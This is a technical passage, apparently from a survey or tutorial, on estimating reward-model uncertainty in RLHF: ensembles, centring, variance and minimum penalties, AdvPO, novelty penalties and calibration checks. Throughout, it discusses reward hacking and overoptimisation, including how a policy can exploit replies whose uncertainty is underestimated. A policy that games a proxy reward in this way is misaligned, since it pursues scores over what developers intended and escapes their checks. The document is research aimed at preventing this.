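The formula for $H$ also counts every vote as independent evidence. Suppose the 400 votes on formality came from 20 people who each answered 20 times and never changed their minds. The data would then contain only 20 independent answers, and the standard deviation should be about 0.41 instead of 0.10.

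## What disagreement between reward models measures

An ensemble can expose differences between optima that the Laplace approximation misses. Developers train several reward models on the same task, vary something between the training runs, and compare the scores. If $K$ members give a reply $y$ the rewards $r_1(y), \dots, r_K(y)$, the ensemble's estimate and its uncertainty are

$$\bar r(y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k r_k(y), \qquad s(y) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k \big(r_k(y)-\bar r(y)\big)^2}$$

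Neither formula contains the human votes or the true reward, so the meaning of $s(y)$ depends on what varied between the members and how much of that variation remained after training.

### What differs between members

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell popularised the method in 2017 under the name "deep ensembles". They trained the same network several times from different random starting weights. Zhang, Chen and colleagues say in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) that these ensembles estimate uncertainty better than Bayesian neural networks do.

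A reward model for text normally starts from a pretrained language model, so a new random seed changes only the order of the training data and the starting weights of the linear head. Full copies also take many parameters, $K(M+L)$ for $K$ copies of a language model with $M$ parameters and a head with $L$. Zhang and colleagues tried two designs that use fewer. Sharing one language model among $K$ heads takes $M+KL$ parameters, and adding a LoRA adapter with $A$ parameters for each member takes $M+KL+KA$.

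| What differs | What disagreement can show | What it leaves out | Cost of $K$ members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Different solutions that fit the same votes | The effect of having collected other votes | $K$ training runs and $K$ full models in memory |
| Resampled votes | The effect of having collected other votes | Anything on which there are no votes | The same |
| Pretraining seed | Different features learned before any votes | Gaps in the text and votes that all members share | $K$ pretraining runs as well |
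| Heads on a shared network | Different weightings of the same features | Features the network lacks | One network and $K$ small heads |
| LoRA adapters | Small changes to the features | Features far from the shared network's | One network, $K$ adapters and $K$ scoring passes |
| Dropout masks | How heavily a score relies on a few units | How many votes support the score | One model and $K$ scoring passes |

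Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* that a policy trained with three heads on a shared network did about as well as one trained with three full reward models. This doesn't show that the heads disagree about the same replies as the full models do. Ahmed and colleagues also cite Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that ensembles work better when each member has its own pretraining run, which few developers can afford for a large model.

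The members of a LoRA ensemble also start with identical features, because training normally begins with a random $A$ and with $B$ at zero, which makes the product $BA$ zero for every member. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that such ensembles gave poor uncertainty estimates and suspected that the members were too alike. They stacked the members' $A$ matrices and added a training term that favors a high ratio of the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) to the Frobenius norm (the root of the sum of their squares). For two members whose $A$ is a single row of length 1, the ratio is 1 if the rows are identical and 1.41 if they are at right angles. The resulting five-member ensemble trained only 1.25% of the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model, and its uncertainty rose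 more gradually as the policy moved away from its starting point.

Ensemble members with different weights can still produce the same rewards. Zhai and colleagues also fit the ensemble's average reward to the votes, rather than each member's own reward. If one member added any function to its reward and another subtracted the same function, the fit would not change, so the votes do not constrain how much the members disagree. Giving each member its own loss avoids this.

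Dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed as a source of uncertainty estimates in 2016, needs only one trained model. During training it sets a random share of the network's units to zero. If it stays on during scoring, each pass gives a slightly different reward. For a linear head that drops each feature with probability $p$ and scales up the rest to compensate, the variance is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i \theta_i^2 z_i^2$$

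Suppose a million votes have fixed the weight on formality at 1, while there are no votes on medical detail and regularisation holds its weight at 0. With a dropout rate of $p = 0.1$, the standard deviation is 0.33 for one unit of formality and 0 for one unit of medical detail, but it should be larger for medical detail because there are no votes on it. Deeper networks also drop hidden units, which may make the failure less severe, but the spread still depends on a dropout rate that the developer chose.

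### Centring the rewards and counting the members

Each member's rewards include an arbitrary offset for every prompt, which the votes don't determine, and these offsets can hide the disagreement that matters. Suppose the offsets have a standard deviation of 10 across members, and that without them the members' rewards would have a standard deviation of 1 for one reply and 3 for another. If the offsets are independent of the rest, the variances add, and the raw standard deviations are 10.05 and 10.44. The second is then only about 4% larger than the first, instead of three times as large.

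The remedy is to centre the rewards first, by subtracting each member's average reward over a common set of replies to the same prompt. Centring each member's rewards over the whole dataset is not enough, because the offset can change from prompt to prompt. Zhai and colleagues make a different correction, subtracting the average uncertainty of earlier replies from each new uncertainty. That correction would leave a difference of 0.39 between the two replies in the example, instead of 2.

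Members of an ensemble can also differ in scale. One that trained for longer may spread its scores further apart without changing their order. Dividing each member's rewards by their standard deviation removes this difference but can also remove real disagreement about how many people would prefer the better reply.

Even after centring, a handful of members gives a poor estimate of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, give its relative error as

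$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{K-1}}$$

which holds if the members' rewards are normally distributed. The error is 71% with five members and 47% with ten, and reducing it to 10% takes 201 members. With five members and a true standard deviation of 1, the estimate falls between 0.35 and 1.67 in 95% of cases. If two replies are equally uncertain and the members' errors on them are independent, one reply still appears more than twice as uncertain as the other about 21% of the time. Out of 1,000 equally uncertain replies, about three would get an estimate below a fifth of the true value, and a policy searching for high scores with low uncertainty might well find them.

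(Some formulas, including that of Zhai and colleagues, divide by $K$ instead of $K-1$. With five members this lowers the standard deviation by 11%.)

### The spread of one training procedure

Disagreement between reward models measures how much the results of one training procedure vary when the developer changes the seed, the data or some other part of it. This spread can be very different from that of a Bayesian posterior, which covers all possible reward functions and weights each by how plausible it was beforehand and how well it explains the votes.

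The difference is easy to calculate in the earlier example, which has 400 evenly split votes on formality, none on medical detail and a prior standard deviation of 1. The table compares the posterior with four large ensembles of linear heads, all trained to convergence by gradient descent.

| Source of uncertainty | Formality | Medical detail |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian posterior | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| Random seeds, with regularisation | 0 | 0 |
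| Random seeds, no regularisation, starting weights with standard deviation 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Resampled votes, with regularisation | 0.10 | 0 |
| Resampled votes, with each member regularised towards its own random draw from the prior | 0.10 | 1.0 |

With regularisation, the loss has a single minimum and every seed leads to it. Without regularisation, the votes still determine the weight on formality, but the weight on medical detail never moves from its starting value. The disagreement of 0.02 is just the spread chosen for the random starting values. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) derives the general result for models that fit a fixed dataset exactly. If the starting weights have standard deviation $\alpha$ and the prior has standard deviation $\tau$, the ensemble's variance in the directions that the data don't determine is $(\alpha/\tau)^2$ times the posterior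 variance. Here that factor is 0.0004.

The two variances in those directions are equal if $\alpha = \tau$. To match the posterior on formality too, the ensemble must also reflect the randomness of the votes. The last ensemble in the table meets both conditions, so it reproduces the posterior. But its value of 1.0 for medical detail comes from the prior, as it does in the Laplace approximation. An ensemble of deep networks is not guaranteed to match the posterior in a similar way.

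Deep networks have many minima, so different random seeds can lead to different solutions even with regularisation. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) splits the variation between trained models into a part due to which data were sampled and a part due to randomness in training. An ensemble that varies only the seed captures the training part, which appeared to be the larger one in the paper's experiments. This gives some reason to trust such ensembles of fully trained networks, but it doesn't apply to regularised linear heads on fixed features, where all of the variation at convergence comes from the data.

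### Agreement and error

Suppose the members' rewards and the true reward $r^*$ are all centred in the same way. For any one reply, the members' average squared error then splits exactly into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (r_k - r^*)^2 = (\bar r - r^*)^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (r_k - \bar r)^2$$

The last term, the disagreement, equals the amount by which averaging the members reduces the squared error. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), which applies ensembles to forecasts of El Niño, uses the same identity for predicted probabilities and notes that the disagreement can be computed without knowing the right answer. Computing the other term, the squared error of the average, requires the right answer, and the disagreement puts no upper limit on it.

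In the length example, five members might have learned slightly different straight lines and assigned rewards of 1.78, 1.79, 1.80, 1.81 and 1.82 to an answer at $x = 2$, where the true reward is zero. Their average squared error is 3.2402, and disagreement accounts for only 0.0002 of it. High disagreement is more informative because it sets a lower limit on the average squared error. If five centred rewards are spread widely, most of them must be wrong, whatever the true reward is.

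In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026), graph networks with different starting weights converged to nearly the same function, and they kept agreeing when the inputs changed and their errors grew. Graph networks smooth their inputs in a way that seems to encourage this agreement, so the result may not transfer to language models. But sharing a pretrained network can also make reward models agree. According to Ahmed and colleagues, Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that disagreement between heads on a shared network was only weakly related to error on summarisation tasks. Ahmed and colleagues suspect that the relation is stronger for open-ended questions. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, points out that an ensemble never compares a new input with its training data, so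 experiments are needed to check whether disagreement detects unfamiliar inputs.

### How much identically configured reward models differ

Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, measured disagreement among ten reward models built on Gemma-2B-it, a small open language model. They trained the models on about 50,000 comparisons pooled from eight public datasets, then scored the preferred replies in four categories of RewardBench. In the reported distributions, the median variance across the ten rewards exceeded 3.8, a standard deviation of about 2. A reward gap of that size corresponds to about 88% of people agreeing on which of two replies is better.

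Some of that variance could come from arbitrary offsets. To test this, Banerjee and Gopalan also computed the variance of the difference between the preferred and rejected replies' rewards, where a constant offset cancels. This variance was also substantial, so the members were not just shifted copies of each other. They might still have differed partly in scale. If one member puts a reply ahead by 2 and another puts the same reply ahead by 4, their gaps differ but their rankings agree. The ensemble ranked 95.6% of pairs correctly in the Chat category, so the variance of single rewards can be high even when the rankings are accurate. In Chat Hard it ranked only 44.5% correctly.

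*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) repeats these measurements with ten linear heads on one frozen network, though it describes them as ten independently trained models. Training the full network with one head took 51 hours on four GPUs, and training the ten heads took another 7. The ensemble fits in 9.34 gigabytes, whereas ten full models would need about 90.

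The network computes all ten scores in one forward pass, and training minimises the sum of the ten losses, so every head learns from the same comparisons in the same order. The heads therefore differ only in their starting weights, except that the first had already been trained with the network. With regularisation, enough further training would bring them all to the same minimum. They trained for only half a pass through the data, so part of the measured disagreement is probably left over from their random starting weights. Ten separate models could disagree more than these heads do, or less.

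*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports how much benchmark results change when the whole reward model is retrained. Across five seeds, the overall RewardBench 2 score varied by only about 0.011, but the score on the part that tests subtle differences in preference varied by 0.072. Even when average scores are stable, reward models can disagree about individual replies. Two models that each rank 90% of pairs correctly may disagree on up to 20% of them.

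### Averaging the weights instead

Running several reward models on every reply takes a lot of compute. WARM, which Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2024, averages the weights of several reward models into one. The resulting model gives exactly the ensemble's average reward if the members are linear heads on the same features, and roughly that reward if they are whole networks whose weights are close together. All the members still have to be trained, but scoring needs only one network.

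A single network gives only one score, so there is no disagreement to measure. Hahami and colleagues describe this as giving up information about the reward's distribution in exchange for robustness. A developer could keep the separate reward models to measure uncertainty, but would then lose the efficiency of using a single network.

Weight averaging also works only if the members' weights correspond. For example, reversing the signs of both matrices in a LoRA adapter doesn't change its output, but averaging the original matrices with the reversed ones gives zero, which removes the adapter's effect. Starting all the members from the same pretrained weights makes such mismatches less likely, but it also tends to make an ensemble's members agree.

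### Models that output a mean and a variance

A single reward model can also output a mean and a variance for each reply. Lou and colleagues trained such a model in 2024. In the same year, according to Hahami and colleagues, Dorka used quantile regression to learn a whole distribution of rewards, which can have several peaks.

The variance in such models mainly captures disagreement among people, which more votes will not reduce. In another experiment, Banerjee and colleagues try to estimate this kind of variation by prompting a language model for the range of scores that a diverse population would give a text. If the range is 40 to 80 and scores are treated as uniform across it, the standard deviation is 11.5. This figure is the language model's guess about how much people differ and does not measure the model's uncertainty about them.

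Pairwise votes also make it hard to separate the variance from the mean. If A's reward is exactly 1 higher than B's, 73% of people choose A. The share is almost the same if the gap is normally distributed with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2.76. Votes on that pair alone cannot distinguish the two cases, though comparisons with other replies may help. On replies unlike any that people have judged, the network has to extrapolate the variance too, so the variance can be as wrong as the mean.

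An ensemble of these models can in principle separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The average of the members' variances estimates the aleatoric part, and the variance of their means measures the disagreement between members. If five members all give a reply a variance of about 4 and their centred means lie within 0.1 of each other, they all predict that people disagree about the reply, though they could all be wrong.

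## Lowering the reward where the model is uncertain

An ensemble produces several scores for each reply, but training a policy takes a single number. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining the scores of $K$ members:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \bar r, \qquad R_{\text{min}} = \min_k r_k, \qquad R_{\text{var}} = \bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (r_k - \bar r)^2$$

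The mean is not pessimistic, because if one of five members overrates a bad reply by 20 points, the mean rises by 4. The minimum protects against this if at least one member does not overrate the reply. The last rule subtracts a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance, so a reply loses reward when the members disagree about it.

The minimum is especially sensitive to the arbitrary offsets that votes leave undetermined. If one member scores every reply to a prompt 10 points lower than the others do, the minimum is nearly always that member's score, regardless of the other members' scores. The variance rule is sensitive to scale, because doubling every score doubles the mean and the minimum but quadruples the variance. A $\lambda$ that works for one ensemble may therefore be far too large for another.

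### Results with a simulated judge

Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' design, using a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters and pairs of replies to 46,000 prompts. They also made a second version of the dataset with 25% of the labels flipped, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate. Their main ensemble had five reward models with 44 million parameters each, trained on identical data with different random seeds.

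In best-of-N selection with up to 12,500 replies, the minimum and the variance rule showed no overoptimisation on either dataset. The mean overoptimised when some labels were flipped. All three rules ended with a higher gold score than the average for single reward models, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones. These percentages depend on where the gold model's zero lies, which is arbitrary. A rise from 1.0 to 1.3 is 30%, but adding 1 to every score makes it 15%.

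Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance rule reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it, with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably.

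With randomly flipped labels, the variance between members on the policy's replies grew during training to about 2.5 times its starting value when the policy maximised the mean, but to only about 1.2 times under the variance rule. So the penalty kept the policy among replies on which the members agreed. Random flips are easy for an ensemble to handle, though. Human mistakes can be biased in the same direction on many replies, and all the members may then learn the same bias.

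*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the minimum to direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. A reply's implicit reward depends on how much more probable the trained policy makes it than the reference model does. The method centres each ensemble member's rewards on its average for other replies to the same prompt, which removes the offsets, and then takes the lowest reward across the ensemble.

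### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from a single formula. Suppose the possible rewards of a reply have a distribution $p$, which for an ensemble gives each member's score equal weight. An imaginary adversary may replace $p$ with another distribution $Q$ to make the expected reward as low as possible, but has to pay $\beta$ for every nat of KL divergence between the two:

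$$\tilde r = \min_Q \big\{\, \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p) \,\big\}$$

The best choice for the adversary is $Q(r) = p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}/C$, where $C = \mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The cost $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ is then $-\mathbb{E}_Q[r] - \beta \log C$. The expected rewards cancel, which leaves

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

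If $\beta$ is very large, changing the distribution costs too much, and $\tilde r$ approaches the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the lowest score dominates the expectation and $\tilde r$ approaches the minimum. If $p$ is a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the expectation is $\exp(-\mu/\beta + \sigma^2/2\beta^2)$, so

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

which is the variance rule with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$.

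The rules differ most when an ensemble is split. Hahami and colleagues give the example of a ten-member ensemble in which eight members score a suspect reply highly and two do not. If the eight give it 2 and the two give it −2, the mean is 1.2 and the variance, dividing by $K-1$, is 2.84.

| $\beta$ | Exact formula | Gaussian rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.22 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −4.49 |

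At $\beta = 1$, the adversary raises the weight on the two low-scoring members from 20% to 93%. This lowers the expected reward to −1.73 and adds a penalty of 1.27, for a total of −0.46. At $\beta = 0.25$, the Gaussian rule gives −4.49, although no member scores the reply below −2. A policy trained with this rule would prefer a reply that all ten members score at −3 to this one.

Hahami and colleagues nonetheless recommend the Gaussian rule as the default for small ensembles, because a single low score can dominate the exact formula when $\beta$ is small. But a small ensemble also estimates the variance poorly, and a small $\beta$ magnifies that error.

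Hahami and colleagues also suggest setting $\beta$ to the weight of the KL penalty on the policy, so that developers have one fewer setting to tune. This seems doubtful. Coste and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.01 in their experiments, which would make $\lambda$ 50, but they report a PPO run with $\lambda = 0.1$. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that $\beta$ and the KL weight have different roles and need not be equal. Their paper is purely theoretical and has no training experiment to settle the matter.

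The derivation doesn't show that uncertainty should lower a reward. From a Bayesian argument without an adversary, the same paper derives the opposite adjustment, $\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, which raises the reward where the model is uncertain. At $\beta = 1$, it values the split reply at 1.78. A developer who trusted $p$ and only wanted the highest expected reward would use the mean, 1.2. Pessimism therefore needs a further reason, such as distrust of $p$ or a strong aversion to making things worse. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) makes the second reason explicit by defining risk as the probability that the trained policy is no better than the one it started from.

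### Penalties that need no ensemble

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, avoid the cost of an ensemble by using the last-layer features $z$ of one reward model. Their uncertainty is

$$u(z) = b\,\sqrt{z^\top M^{-1} z}, \qquad M = cI + \sum_i z_i z_i^\top$$

where $b$ and $c$ are constants and the sum runs over every reply in the comparisons. This looks like the Laplace formula, but the Laplace matrix adds up the differences within pairs, whereas $M$ adds up the replies one at a time. It measures how familiar a reply's features are, which is not the same as how much the votes reveal about them. In Zhu and colleagues' example, 400 comparisons between replies with features (1, 1) and (1, 0) reveal nothing about the first feature. With $c = 1$, however, the formula gives one unit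 of that feature an uncertainty of only $0.05b$, less than the $0.07b$ for the second feature, which the votes do address.

They prove that, assuming an infinitely wide network, the error of the reward is at most $u(z)$ plus a constant. They leave out the constant, which doesn't affect comparisons of uncertainty between two replies but means that $u(z)$ alone doesn't bound the error.

The training method, AdvPO, takes the worst case over an ellipsoid of last-layer weights, much as the pessimistic policy of Zhu and colleagues does. Because one set of weights applies to all the policy's replies, errors can cancel. Suppose half the replies have a feature value of 1 and the other half −1. An error in the weight raises the reward of one half exactly as much as it lowers the reward of the other, so the expected reward is still right and AdvPO applies no penalty. Penalising each reply separately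 would lower the reward of both halves. AdvPO also measures reward relative to a set of acceptable reference replies to avoid being too pessimistic.

In an experiment with a gold model, the uncertainty rose with the gap between the proxy and gold rewards. Zhang and colleagues then trained policies on human preferences and had GPT-4 and human labellers compare the replies. The percentages below exclude ties.

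| AdvPO against | Dialogue: won / lost | Summaries: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31 / 20 | 75 / 18 |
| PPO with reference replies | 35.5 / 25 | 55 / 39 |
| Penalty on each reply, same uncertainty | 36 / 24.5 | 67 / 30 |
| Penalty from an ensemble of three smaller models | 43 / 30.5 | 77 / 20 |
| AdvPO without reference replies | 36.5 / 30.5 | 74 / 17 |

On summaries, AdvPO beat its own version without reference replies about as clearly as it beat ordinary PPO. The reference replies, which were good in this dataset, probably account for much of the gain. Pessimism seems to help too, since AdvPO also beat PPO that used the same reference replies.

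Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimate uncertainty without using the comparisons. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features for a reply, using ordinary outputs of the policy on school mathematics problems from GSM8K. If the network predicts a reply's features badly, the reply is presumably unusual, so they subtract a multiple of the squared prediction error from its reward. Reinforcement learning methods have long added the same kind of error to the reward to encourage exploration.

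They tested the method by selecting among up to 512 replies from a 3-billion-parameter model. The table shows accuracy at 512 replies and, in brackets, the highest accuracy at any number of replies.

| Test | Reward only | Reward and penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% (79.3%) | 81.1% (82.6%) | 80.3% (81.3%) |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% (11.5%) | 10.1% (12.3%) | 11.9% (13.6%) |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7% (17.3%) | 11.0% (18.5%) | 22.1% (22.9%) |

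The penalty helped on all three tests, even though the small network had been trained only on GSM8K. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical reply worked best. This is good evidence that unusual replies were often wrong, but it doesn't show that the prediction error measures the reward model's uncertainty. A more accurate predictor gave slightly worse results, which Yu and colleagues attribute to its ability to reconstruct unusual replies too. Some of the benefit may come from penalising replies that lack the required format. In one of their examples, the reply that the reward model scored highest among 1,000 was wrong and lacked the required answer format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place.

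Pessimism can also go into the reward model itself. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start with an ordinary reward model and repeatedly let it choose the best of several replies. They then adjust its parameters to lower the chosen reply's score relative to a reference reply, while a second term in the loss keeps the model's predictions close to the human votes. With $\pi_r$ for the policy that selects replies using reward $r$, the loss is

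$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_r}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r] + \eta \cdot \text{preference loss}(r)$$

This method needs no separate uncertainty estimate, because a score can fall without worsening the fit to the votes only where the votes don't constrain it. In the length example, a flexible reward model could lower its score at $x = 2$, far from any vote, and fit the votes almost as well. A model whose only feature is $x$ could do so only by flattening the whole line, which would worsen its fit. On a summarisation dataset, the method raised the win rate of best-of-N selection against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. Policies trained with PPO on the pessimistic reward also did well without any KL penalty, although they had moved far from the original distribution. This suggests that distance from the starting policy is a crude proxy for uncertainty.

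### How much to subtract

A penalty only stops a policy if it eventually grows faster than the predicted reward. In the length example, the true optimum is at $x = 1$ and the fitted reward is $0.9x$. With 10,000 votes and $x$ as the only feature, the Laplace approximation gave a standard deviation of about $0.1x$. Subtracting $\lambda$ standard deviations leaves

$$(0.9 - 0.1\lambda)\,x$$

which is still a straight line. If $\lambda$ is below 9 the policy makes its answers longer without limit, and above 9 it makes them as short as it can. No value of $\lambda$ puts the peak at 1.

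Subtracting $\lambda$ times the variance gives $0.9x - 0.01\lambda x^2$, which peaks at $x = 45/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the value that worked best for Coste and colleagues in best-of-N selection, the policy would stop at 90. A $\lambda$ of 45 would put the peak at the true optimum, $x = 1$, but finding that value requires knowing where the optimum is. Adding $x^2$ as a feature helps much more than tuning $\lambda$. With that feature, the estimate at $x = 2$ was 2.4 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so subtracting one standard deviation makes the reward there negative.

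Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values of $\lambda$ worked well for their ensembles, and Yu and colleagues found the same for fairly strong penalties. Both groups could measure success with a gold model or an answer key. A developer who has only the proxy reward can't tell whether $\lambda$ is too small, because the proxy score will look good either way.

### The assumption that uncertainty bounds error

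All these penalties rely on the reward being roughly right wherever the estimated uncertainty is low. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, writes this out as an assumption:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\hat r - r^*|\,\big] \le f(\sigma_m, \sigma_h)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the proxy reward, $r^*$ is the true reward, $\sigma_m$ is the disagreement within an ensemble, $\sigma_h$ is the disagreement among human annotators, and $f$ increases with both $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_h$.

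A stronger version of the assumption would give a useful guarantee. Suppose the error of every single reply $y$ is at most $f(y)$. Then $\hat r(y) - f(y)$ never exceeds the true reward. If a search picks the reply $\hat y$ with the highest value of this lower bound, and $y^*$ is the truly best reply, then

$$r^*(\hat y) \;\ge\; \hat r(\hat y) - f(\hat y) \;\ge\; \hat r(y^*) - f(y^*) \;\ge\; r^*(y^*) - 2f(y^*)$$

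The search therefore loses at most twice the uncertainty about the best reply, no matter how wrong the reward is for other replies.

But a bound that holds only on average gives no such protection, because a search favours replies whose reward is overestimated and, once there is a penalty, replies whose uncertainty is underestimated.

A made-up example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 replies that all have a true reward of zero. The reward model's errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 for the 980 familiar replies and 3 for the 20 unfamiliar ones. The uncertainty estimate is correct for 99% of the replies, but it gives 1 instead of 3 for 10 of the unfamiliar ones.

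| Highest-scoring reply comes from | No penalty | Minus one estimated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 980 familiar replies | 6% | 15% |
| 10 unfamiliar, correct estimate | 47% | 17% |
| 10 unfamiliar, estimate too low | 47% | 68% |

The penalty helps somewhat because familiar replies win more often. It also lowers the reward for unfamiliar replies with high estimated uncertainty, and most of the winners then come from the 1% of replies for which the uncertainty estimate is wrong. A policy trained on this penalised reward would learn to write more such replies.

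Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, bound the effect of selection on an ensemble's mean score. Leaving aside any constant offset for the prompt, the expected overestimate of the chosen reply among $N$ candidates is at most

$$\sqrt{2v\log N}$$

where $v$ describes the size of the error that remains after averaging the members (for normally distributed errors, it is the variance). With five members whose errors have a variance of 1 and are independent, $v$ is 0.2. The bound is then 0.96 for 10 candidates and 1.94 for 12,500. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, $v$ is 0.6 and the bounds are 1.66 and 3.36. The logarithm is reassuring because the bound grows slowly with the amount of search. But $v$ depends on errors that the members share, and Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can't reveal those errors.

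For an adaptive search, the bound holds only if the errors remain centred on zero and equally well controlled given everything observed so far. Reinforcement learning makes this condition hard to satisfy. If the policy produces a phrase that the reward model scores too highly, the next update makes the phrase more common, and the errors on the new replies are no longer centred on zero.

This kind of selection would not, on average, bias the estimates of a correct Bayesian posterior. The posterior mean allows for the chance that a high score is partly luck, so it remains the right expectation for whichever reply the search chooses. The posteriors and ensembles described so far lack this guarantee, because they depend on assumed features, priors and choice models that may be wrong. The gradient penalty of Ackermann and colleagues avoids this weakness because it doesn't use an uncertainty estimate,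 but it depends on the assumption that wrong rewards are sharp.

### Good replies that look unfamiliar

Penalizing uncertainty also lowers the reward for good but unfamiliar replies. Suppose an unfamiliar reply has an estimated reward of 3 with a standard deviation of 2, and a routine reply has an estimated reward of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. If both estimates are correct, the unfamiliar reply is much better, but it scores lower once the penalty exceeds about 1.11 times each reply's standard deviation.

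Zhai and colleagues saw signs of this trade-off in experiments with LoRA ensembles. Maximising the ensemble's mean led to substantial overoptimisation, and penalising uncertainty eliminated it. The penalised policy had a higher gold score but a lower proxy score, and Zhai and colleagues suggest that the penalty keeps the policy away from unfamiliar outputs, whether good or bad. Using the ensemble's minimum as the reward has a similar drawback. Hahami and colleagues report that Eisenstein and colleagues found the minimum can do worse than the mean when an ensemble is small or its members are too alike.

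Yu and colleagues make the same complaint about an earlier method by Huang and colleagues, which keeps the distribution of selected replies close to the original policy's. They consider it too conservative because it treats all unusual replies alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. Their penalty varies from reply to reply, but it is still based on how unusual a reply is, so an excellent solution in an unusual style would lose reward.

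Singha's experiments show how much reward this approach can lose. The method divides an action's estimated value by a factor that grows with uncertainty, instead of subtracting a penalty. In a 10-by-10 grid world with three traps that draw the agent away from the goal by giving rewards, it reduced trap visits over the last 100 episodes from 4,290 to 274. The average reward fell from 166 to 1.2. Most of that drop is intended, because the baseline got its high reward from the traps. But reaching the goal is worth 10, so the agent may seldom have reached it. The uncertainty about human judgements came from three simulated annotators, so the experiments don't show whether real people would disagree where a reward is misleading.

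Division, unlike subtraction, can also make a bad action look better when the model is uncertain about it. If an action has an estimated value of −4 and the factor is 4, its score rises to −1. Singha proves that scores fall with uncertainty only for actions with positive values. Rewards learned from comparisons have an arbitrary zero, so adding a constant to all of them can change whether uncertainty lowers or raises a reply's score.

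## Why a local uncertainty estimate is hard to check

Subtracting uncertainty from a reward is only safe if the uncertainty estimate is large enough for every reply that the policy might exploit, so a developer would like to check it reply by reply. Votes determine only differences in reward, so the developer has to check the estimate for the gap between two replies or, equivalently, for the share of people who would prefer one of them. Suppose a reward model predicts that 65% of people prefer reply A to reply B, with a 90% interval from 55% to 75%. The true share is a fixed number that either lies in the interval or doesn't, so the 90% has to describe many intervals produced in the same way, nine in ten of which should contain the true share. A local estimate is correct if this holds among cases like the one at hand, not only on average over a dataset.

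### One vote per pair

To find out whether the interval contains the true share, we first have to measure that share. With $n$ independent votes on the same pair and a true share $p$, the observed share has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For $p = 0.65$ and a standard error of 0.05, we need

$$n = \frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{0.05^2} = 91$$

Preference datasets usually hold one vote per pair, or a few. Even with 91 votes on a pair, the estimated reward gap is 0.62 with a standard error of 0.22. Those votes also test the interval on only one pair, and a good 90% interval misses in one case out of ten. Estimating the coverage rate to within about 3 percentage points requires 100 such pairs, or 9,100 votes. Even then, errors in the measured vote shares will make some good intervals appear to miss.

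Single votes on many different pairs can't replace repeated votes on the same pair. If a model's belief about the share of votes for A has mean $m$ and variance $v$, its predicted probability that the next vote goes to A is $m$, whatever $v$ is. A model that puts the share at exactly 65% therefore predicts single votes as well as one whose belief ranges from 30% to 100% with a mean of 65%. Unless we assume that similar pairs have similar shares, we can't use single votes to determine which model has the right variance, however many we collect.

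Two votes on the same pair do carry this information, because they agree with probability

$$1 - 2m(1-m) + 2v$$

If each pair in a group is judged twice and the average share is 65%, the two votes agree 54.5% of the time when every pair's share is exactly 65%, and 62.5% of the time when the shares vary with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With about 155 pairs, that difference is two standard errors. But this checks the spread only for the whole group, not for any one pair.

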